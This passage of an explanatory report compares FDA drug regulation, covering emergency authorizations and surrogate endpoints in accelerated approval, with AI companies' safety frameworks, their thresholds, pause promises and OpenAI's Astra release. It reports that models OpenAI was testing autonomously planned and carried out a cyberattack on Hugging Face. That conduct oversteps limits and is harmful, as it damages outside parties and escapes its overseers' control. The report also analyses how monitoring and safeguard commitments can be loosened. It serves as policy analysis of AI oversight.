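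That advice was followed only in part. After the authorization, Pfizer and BioNTech offered the vaccine to volunteers who had received the placebo, and within months most of them had taken it. Refusing them a vaccine that prevented 95% of cases would have been hard to justify. But researchers studying how long protection lasted then had to rely largely on comparisons without a placebo group.

### How the permissions ended

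An emergency authorization has no expiry date. The general public health emergency for Covid-19 ended in May 2023, but the authorizations continued because they depend on separate declarations. Once a product has been authorized for more than a year, the law requires the health secretary to explain the obstacles to full approval to its maker in writing, but it sets no deadline for the maker to get that approval.

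The Covid-19 vaccines moved gradually to full approval, starting with Pfizer and BioNTech's for people aged 16 and over in August 2021. On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the remaining emergency authorizations for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines and approved updated versions for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at higher risk. The minimum age for the younger group was six months for Moderna's, five years for Pfizer's and 12 for Novavax's, according to RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, presented the decisions as fulfilling his promises, including one to end the Covid-19 emergency.

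FDA's notice, *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), gives two main reasons for revoking the authorizations. Approved vaccines were now available for many of the people the authorizations covered, and widespread immunity had made severe illness less common. The notice states that FDA did not base the decision on safety concerns.

When the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorization, it cited trial results and found that the drug no longer met the legal criteria. It revoked the vaccines' authorizations on the much looser ground of "other circumstances". The existence of approved alternatives is a good reason to end an emergency authorization, but the approved vaccines covered only some of the people the authorizations had covered. Healthy children under 12 lost their authorized vaccines and had no approved vaccine labeled for them, although doctors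 could still prescribe one off label. The FDA published its reasons, as the law requires, but its discretion to authorize products quickly also allowed it to revoke those authorizations without showing that the products had failed any test.

Kennedy's department began ending the rest in June 2026. The declarations for Covid-19 tests, protective masks and other devices end on 26 December 2026, 180 days after the decision, under a notice summarised by Rural Health Information Hub (2026). The declaration for drugs ends a year after the decision, on 29 June 2027, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page, which also gives that date for biological products. It will by then have lasted more than seven years. The law requires advance notice so that companies have time to deal with their remaining stock.

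The FDA approved updated vaccines for the 2026–27 season through its ordinary process in August 2026. Williams (2026), in *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines targeting XFG ‘Stratus’ variant*, lists products from Moderna, Pfizer-BioNTech and Novavax-Sanofi, and CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines* describes the eligible groups as people over 65 and younger people with chronic conditions. Several treatments, including remdesivir, also have full approval. Paxlovid, an antiviral pill, is fully approved for certain adults, but its use in adolescents still depends on an emergency authorization. Unless the FDA approves it for adolescents by June 2027, doctors will be able to prescribe it to them only off label.

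## How do surrogate endpoints fail, and how have companies exploited them?

When the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine in March 2020, it assumed that less virus would mean healthier patients. It made that guess in a hurry, but it has also approved hundreds of drugs in ordinary times based on similar guesses. These guesses get useful drugs to patients years early when they are right, but when they are wrong, patients take drugs that do nothing or that kill some of them.

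### When does a surrogate predict the real outcome?

People with low cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and statins, which lower cholesterol, help prevent them. Combined hormone therapy for women after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, but in 2002 a large randomised trial found that it increased heart disease. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, use this case to argue that a surrogate can mislead however closely it tracks the disease.

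Their main example is polyps, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of 1,000 people on placebo get polyps, and 40 of those polyps turn into cancer. In another 1,000 people, a drug prevents 100 polyps, all of them harmless, which leaves 300 polyps and the same 40 cancers. A trial that counted polyps would show a 25% reduction, even though every cancer began as a polyp and the drug prevented none of them. If the drug also made the remaining polyps more dangerous, it would increase the number of cancers while reducing the number of polyps.

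In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to avoid this error. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, quotes his definition: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. His main criterion is that patients with the same surrogate result face the same risk of the real outcome, whichever treatment they had. The polyp drug example fails this criterion because, among people with polyps, 13% of those on the drug develop cancer, compared with 10% of those on placebo.

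The criterion is hard to apply because researchers can check it only with a trial that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and once they have that trial, they don't need the surrogate to judge that drug. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

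Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote in 1996 that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A surrogate is useful only if the treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the patient. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, a 2020 paper by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, explains why this prediction often fails. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease rather than a cause of harm. The disease may also harm patients in several ways, only one of which the surrogate reflects. And the drug may help or harm patients in ways the surrogate doesn't reflect.

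Statisticians can test a surrogate by comparing many finished trials to see whether the drugs that moved the surrogate most also helped patients most. Blood pressure is a reliable surrogate by this test for blood pressure drugs. Tumour shrinkage is a much weaker one for checkpoint inhibitors, which release the immune system to attack cancer. Across 24 trials, the correlation between the effect on shrinkage and the effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). The correlation with the effect on survival was 0.42 for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

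DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class. The FDA had a similar worry about triglycerides when it withdrew its agreement with Amarin. The same worry is reasonable for AI benchmarks that stand in for real-world harm.

### The drugs that calmed the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that they would prevent sudden deaths. By the late 1980s, doctors were prescribing drugs of this type to hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

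The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It recruited people who had had a heart attack within the past two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in every patient before the comparison began. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide or flecainide, or to a matching placebo.

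After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Nonfatal heart attacks, heart failure and fainting were about equally common in the two groups, so investigators would have missed the harm if they had counted only nonfatal events.

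*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that the companies already had records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, and that nothing in those records pointed to an effect this serious. People with damaged hearts often die, so a doctor whose patient dies while taking a heart drug will usually blame the disease. A placebo group was probably needed to show that the drugs caused many of the deaths.

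CAST usually serves as an example of an honest mistake, in which a sensible theory turned out to be wrong. But *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the scholar Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests badly biased the research. Both views may be partly true, because people scrutinize a plausible theory less than they should when it also helps sell drugs.

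*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart problems, whom the investigators had not studied. Flecainide remains a common treatment for other rhythm disorders.

### Accelerated approval, from AIDS to cancer

In October 1988, about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. At the time, most people with AIDS died within a couple of years, and a trial that waited for deaths would do little for the patients who died during it. In 1991 the agency approved the HIV drug didanosine largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The FDA turned this approach into a formal programme in 1992.

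CD4 counts were a mediocre surrogate. In Concorde, a European trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who took the drug zidovudine immediately kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited until they were ill, but did not live longer. The amount of virus in the blood was a better surrogate. In 1995 and 1996 the FDA used accelerated approval for the first protease inhibitors, which cut virus levels sharply when combined with older drugs. The US death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

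Imatinib, a leukaemia pill, is the best-known success of a surrogate endpoint in cancer. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2001 because it reduced the number of cancerous cells in patients' blood and bone marrow. In the main follow-up trial, more than 80% of patients who started on it were alive ten years later. The disease had previously killed most patients within about six years.

By the end of 2023, the FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval to 307 drugs, according to the HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). Neither Congress nor the FDA has set a numerical threshold for "reasonably likely", the legal test for a surrogate, so the test gives officials nearly as much discretion as "may be effective" does in an emergency.

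### The record in cancer

More than 80% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer treatments. Ian Liu and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital examined what happened to the cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. They counted 46 pairs of a drug and a cancer it treats, since the FDA approved some drugs for several cancers. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes these pairs as 46 drugs. There had been more than five years to complete the confirmatory trials for each pair. The breakdown below comes from Hayes (2024), in *Study*.

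| Outcome by mid-2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval, patients lived longer | 14 |
| Converted, better quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted, neither benefit shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Confirmatory trials still running | 7 |

Twenty of the 46 (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better, but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, including nine without evidence of either benefit.

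The 43% is a little unfair to the programme, because it counts the seven unfinished cases as failures. Among the 39 with an outcome, 20 (51%) had shown a benefit. Some of the nine may also help patients. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which can hide a gain in survival, and many trials don't measure quality of life properly. But a confirmatory trial is meant to settle whether a drug helps, and for those nine the question was still open when the FDA gave up most of its leverage over the company.

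Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied a longer period in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), which covers 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 34 (33%) of the 102 converted uses. Quality-of-life results were reported for only 35, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

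These 102 treatments are the programme's successes, so the 33% overstates its record. If none of the 30 withdrawn treatments extended life, the share among all those with an outcome is 26%. However, survival is a demanding standard. Tibau and colleagues also graded the treatments on a European scale that takes account of survival, side effects and quality of life. Of the confirmatory trials they could grade, 47% showed a high benefit and 23% showed a low one.

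None of this amounts to cheating, because some drugs are bound to fail when they are approved on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. A programme in which every drug succeeded would probably be approving them too late. It is different when a company or the FDA turns to a surrogate because the better evidence was disappointing, or when a company delays finding out whether the surrogate correctly predicted a benefit.

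### Aducanumab

Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identical trials, each with about 1,640 patients, and the primary endpoint was a score for memory and daily functioning. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial had succeeded. Patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose declined slightly faster than those on placebo.

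In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten of the 11 said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, because it reduced amyloid. The agency had never asked the advisers whether reducing amyloid would justify accelerated approval, and three of them resigned in protest.

According to HHS OIG, the FDA itself turned to the surrogate. Biogen had applied for regular approval, and FDA staff did the new analysis once that looked unlikely. The FDA's statistical reviewer objected that the investigators had designed the trials to test the clinical endpoint and that nobody had shown a convincing link between amyloid and benefit. HHS OIG found records of 13 meetings between the FDA and Biogen, while congressional investigators said there had been at least 40 in a single year.

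The drug plainly reduced amyloid, but it was unclear whether that helped patients. The FDA pointed to the successful trial, in which patients with less amyloid did better. Yet amyloid also fell substantially in the failed trial, and those patients got no benefit. An official who had committed to amyloid as a surrogate beforehand would have had to explain both results.

Later evidence for amyloid as a surrogate has been stronger. Lecanemab, which Biogen helped develop, received accelerated approval on the same surrogate in January 2023. Its confirmatory trial had already finished, and patients on the drug had declined 27% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on the same scale. The FDA converted it to regular approval that year. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of that size. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused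 to pay for aducanumab outside certain trials. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling aducanumab and ended its confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug works.

### Late confirmatory trials

A company with accelerated approval can sell its drug while the confirmatory trial runs, but may lose the market if the trial fails. It therefore has little reason to hurry unless it expects the trial to succeed. In 2022 the HHS inspector general reviewed 104 drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that 35 were past their original deadlines, four of them by five to nearly 12 years. The resulting report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, estimates that public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs whose trials were late.

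Eteplirsen is the clearest example among the drugs that the inspector general examined closely. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients lack the protein dystrophin. The drug's maker, Sarepta, first sought approval with data meant to show that treated boys could move better. FDA reviewers found those data unreliable, and the agency directed the company to measure dystrophin instead. In the measurements that the FDA relied on, dystrophin rose from about 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. The reviewers thought this increase was too small to help anyone, and the outside advisers voted 8 to 6 against. The head of the drug centre overruled the reviewers, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

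Sarepta was supposed to finish the confirmatory trial in 2021. By early 2025 it had not, so the drug had been on sale for eight years without proof that it worked. Meanwhile the FDA had approved three more drugs for the disease based on similar rises in dystrophin, which was still an unconfirmed surrogate. One reviewer doubted that the evidence met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

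Some trials are late for good reasons. Duchenne is rare, and recruiting patients is hard once doctors can prescribe the drug, as it was with plasma for Covid-19. But Tibau and colleagues found that cancer treatments that turned out to lengthen life took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, against 3.7 years for the rest. That difference is harder to excuse, though part of it arises because large effects show up sooner. Whatever the reason for the delay, a late trial is a sign to patients and doctors that the results may be bad.

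### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The FDA treated early birth as a surrogate for the outcome parents and doctors care about, which is whether the baby lives and is healthy. It granted accelerated approval in 2011 after three rounds of review.

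The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, reported in 2019 and found no benefit for the babies and no effect on the surrogate. Of the women on the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. That October the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favor of withdrawing the drug.

The company refused to take it off the market. A year later the FDA said it intended to withdraw approval, and the company asked for a hearing, which took another two years to arrange. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, three and a half years after the first vote. In the meantime, women kept taking the drug and insurers kept paying for it.

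The company argued that the drug might still work for women at high risk, since women in the confirmatory trial, most of them in Russia and Ukraine, were at much lower risk than those in the original one. The FDA looked for a high-risk group that benefited but did not find one. Testing the idea in a new trial would have been reasonable, but the company wanted to keep selling the drug in the meantime. Under the rules of the time, it lost nothing by contesting the decision and gained years of sales.

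### Confirming one surrogate with another

A company can also pass its confirmatory trial without measuring the outcome the surrogate stood in for. In 2018 FDA officials reviewed 93 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval since 1992. *Accelerated Approval in Oncology* (Mezher, 2018) reports that companies had met their obligations for 51 of them. Overall survival was the endpoint in only 29% of the completed studies. In 39% the endpoint was the time until the cancer grew, and in 26% it was tumour shrinkage, which was usually the measure the accelerated approval had been based on.

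Liu and colleagues found that the FDA had recently become more willing to accept tumour shrinkage as a basis for conversion. None of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on it, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did.

The FDA gave palbociclib, Pfizer's drug for advanced breast cancer, accelerated approval in 2015 because it delayed the cancer's growth, and regular approval in 2017 because a larger trial found the same thing. In that trial, the median time before the cancer progressed was 24.8 months on palbociclib and 14.5 on the comparison treatment. Survival results in 2022 showed that women on palbociclib had lived a median of 53.9 months and the others 51.2, a difference that could easily be chance. A similar drug, ribociclib, extended survival by about a year in a comparable trial, so delayed growth did not reliably predict longer survival even within one class of drugs.

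Pfizer broke no rule, because the FDA had accepted the endpoint. Ten months without the cancer growing is also arguably worth having in itself, particularly if it postpones chemotherapy. If so, the company should be able to show the benefit by asking patients how they feel.

Most cancer drugs never have to undergo a confirmatory trial. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals, most of which were regular approvals, based on surrogates, for wider uses of existing drugs. Regular approvals, unlike accelerated ones, don't require companies to run such a trial.

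### The case for approving early

Waiting for better evidence also harms patients, because some die before the trial ends. According to research that Tibau and colleagues cite, accelerated approval has brought important drugs to patients about three years earlier than the ordinary route. If a cancer kills 10,000 people a year and a drug would save one in ten of them, a three-year delay results in 3,000 preventable deaths.

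The FDA officials who wrote the 2018 review defended the programme as a balance between uncertainty and faster access for people with life-threatening diseases. They also argued that survival and quality of life are often impractical as primary endpoints. Vinay Prasad, then a cancer doctor in Oregon and later the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, replied on Twitter that delays in tumour growth correlate poorly with survival.

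Patients have made the case for approval most forcefully. The six eteplirsen committee members who voted for the drug mostly cited patients' testimony, and three of them were patient or consumer representatives. A family whose son will die of the disease may rationally take a drug with a small chance of helping, and it's hard to see why an official should value that chance differently.

But a patient's willingness to take the risk is a better argument for letting him have the drug than for letting the company postpone the trial. The head of the drug centre had also argued that without approval Sarepta would run out of money to continue its research. That argument would justify approving almost any plausible drug from a small company. Using a drug early can also harm patients, and CAST's patients would have been better off if doctors had waited.

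### Repairs since 2022

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. Companies must report on their progress every six months, according to RAPS.

Some evidence supports the requirement to start confirmatory trials early. In Tibau and colleagues' cohort, treatments whose confirmatory trials had begun before accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The rule will probably save less time than this difference, because companies may start trials sooner when they have more faith in the drug. It should still make recruitment easier.

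The FDA followed up with draft guidance between 2023 and 2025. Under the January 2025 draft, a trial generally counts as under way only when the company has begun enrolling patients and has set a realistic completion date. Without a definition like this, a company could satisfy the law by writing a protocol and announcing the trial.

The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In the confirmatory trial, Pepaxto delayed the cancer's growth by about two months, but patients on it lived a median of 19.8 months, compared with 25.0 on the comparison drug. The difference in survival could have been chance, but the result did not confirm that Pepaxto helped patients live longer. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, after an appeal, whereas the same steps had taken two and a half years with Makena.

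Withdrawals had become more common before the law changed, as the FDA pressed companies to give up uses that had failed. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, count 31 withdrawn cancer approvals, 25 of them since 2020. Doctors sometimes cut back on prescribing a drug for a failed use before the formal decision. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research on four cancer uses that failed their confirmatory trials. Formal withdrawal took between one and 47 months, and prescriptions for at least three of the four fell, though not always to zero.

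The law did less about the decision to approve. It created a council of senior FDA officials to keep accelerated approvals consistent and required it to meet at least three times a year. In 2023 the council met twice and published a one-page report. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify which applications the council must review, and the agency declined. The inspector general had found serious concerns with only three of the 24 approvals in its sample, even though ten were included because critics had already complained about them, so the FDA could fairly say that such cases were rare. But a second opinion would have been most useful in cases like aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena.

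On 14 October 2026 the FDA announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, with more flexible reviews (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). One analyst thought the plan would reduce investors' guesswork about which drugs would win approval. Patients with rare diseases have the strongest claim to early access, because they often have no other treatment. But their confirmatory trials are also the slowest to fill, so if the FDA relaxes the rule that a trial must be under way, they would be the most likely to wait a decade to learn whether their drug works.

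## What thresholds govern AI releases, and have they held?

Most AI capability thresholds, like the legal test for a surrogate endpoint, are stated in words rather than numbers. They appear in safety frameworks that the developers write, interpret and revise themselves. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Two events in 2026 tested how firmly these documents bind the companies. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, before the promise had become hard to keep. In August, OpenAI found that it might have built a model that reached the highest level of cyber ability in its framework.

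### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

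OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to release a model with High capability only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. The framework describes possible safeguards for High models at length but none for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

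OpenAI comes closest to a numerical threshold in its rules on self-improvement, where a model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI also runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it chooses beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed a line. These resemble a pass mark, but the framework does not list the scores, and OpenAI combines them with "holistic judgment". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

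The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic training to make a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. A third threshold concerns AI systems that could plausibly sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors.

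Only the threshold for automated research has a numerical test. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this test in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since July, a steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In principle, a company could hand most of its research to AI and stay below the threshold, as long as its overall progress did not speed up.

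Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to how the FDA judges a drug than only limiting harm would be, but the policy has no measure of benefit. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

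Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, quotes the first level for AI research abilities from version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework. The quoted text refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure. When a model reaches a level, DeepMind prepares a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An earlier version of the framework named three councils with a role in governance, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

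Anthropic tried specifying its tests in advance but gave this up in October 2024, when it replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a general requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the thresholds. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that old tests might miss new risks. These difficulties are real, because a year-old test may be far too easy for a new model. But a developer that chooses its evidence after seeing the results can pick the favorable ones, just as a drug company could if it measured 20 endpoints and then chose which to report.

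### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. One clause required Anthropic to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and to resume only once that security was in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the clause.

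Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

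Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards it had sketched for later levels. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It added that if one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

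Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is by itself a weak reason to drop the promise. In May 2025 Anthropic faced that uncertainty and applied the stronger safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The cost of the later safeguards is a better reason, since a promise that a company expects to break protects nobody. Anthropic could have appeared to keep the promise by defining the later levels so that compliance was easy, but it says it rejected that option.

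*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 and worked on the revision, describes the promise's original aim as a "forcing function". If a company's policy is that it can't safely train a certain kind of model without certain protections, its staff will hurry to build those protections. The critics' obvious objection is that staff have less reason to hurry if the company can rewrite the policy as the deadline approaches.

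In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. On balance, though, it preferred honesty about the constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow.

The promise had already weakened before 2026. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause or delay whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. The October 2024 version allowed temporary measures and promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of that revision. Anthropic did announce the larger 2026 change openly and at length.

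The FDA had 11 years of evidence from large trials when it dropped its limits for diabetes drugs, and those limits applied to the drug companies rather than to the agency itself. Anthropic dropped a limit it had set for itself, before reaching the levels at which that limit would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors near that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It has made no such promise for a race against a careless competitor, the situation it gave as its reason for the change. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may also pause in other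 circumstances, but whether it does is entirely its choice.

The other revisions since February have strengthened some checks and weakened others. Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and the company must now disclose when it removes material from a public report. But it now has to show the complete reports only to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

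### When a competitor releases first

Anthropic's argument about careless competitors appears in other frameworks as a reason to relax safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

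According to Zhu, DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released, while version 2.0 had no such provision. Anthropic is also allowed to consider this. If it is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and trust must approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain how its protections compare with those of its competitors.

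The reasoning is sound when anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a competitor's model, because a second company that refuses to give them prevents little harm and may lose legitimate users. But suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attacks and a competitor's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 85% and still be more protective than the competitor, but attackers would then have two weak models to try. A third developer could cite both companies to justify weakening its own filters.

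The same drift occurs in drug trials when each new antibiotic is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition is met. Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI follows the requirement to announce any change. OpenAI did not say it was using the clause when it announced its first Critical model.

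### Astra and the rule to halt

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face without human direction, as Fortune (2026) reported. Astra, a more capable model still in development, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

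A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out either capability. This follows the logic of a drug safety limit, which requires a company to show that a harm is absent.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
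|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
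| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The framework required OpenAI to halt development, but the company halted only part of it. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described this pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack, so the Critical threshold probably did not trigger it. The threshold did lead OpenAI to stop Astra work that fell short of the new security rules. Other Astra training and testing continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

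The interruption was still substantial. Fortune (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, though the framework uses the word "halt".

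OpenAI has two possible defences. First, the framework's rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not formally conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, when it considered its safeguards ready. Second, the rule stops applying once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company was already imposing stricter controls on 7 August. On this reading, each piece of work could resume once it met those controls.

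But if both defences are right, the rule requires very little. A developer could avoid ever having to halt by delaying its formal conclusion until the safeguards were ready, or by specifying them on the day it reached the threshold. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its rule better than the wording.

### When did OpenAI write the standard?

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Zhu's collection of public frameworks, assembled around the time of Astra's release, has no OpenAI version later than April 2025.

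OpenAI appears to have first publicly stated what Critical requires on 1 September, two days before the release. Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using it to attack well-defended systems, and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough, four days after it had restarted the large training run.

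OpenAI may have had a more detailed internal standard before then. It had defined at least some security requirements by August, and it could hardly have sorted its work into compliant and non-compliant without them. But outsiders saw the standard and the verdict at the same time, which is like a drug company registering its endpoint on the day it announces the result. (The comparison is an inference, since none of OpenAI's announcements mentions drug trials.)

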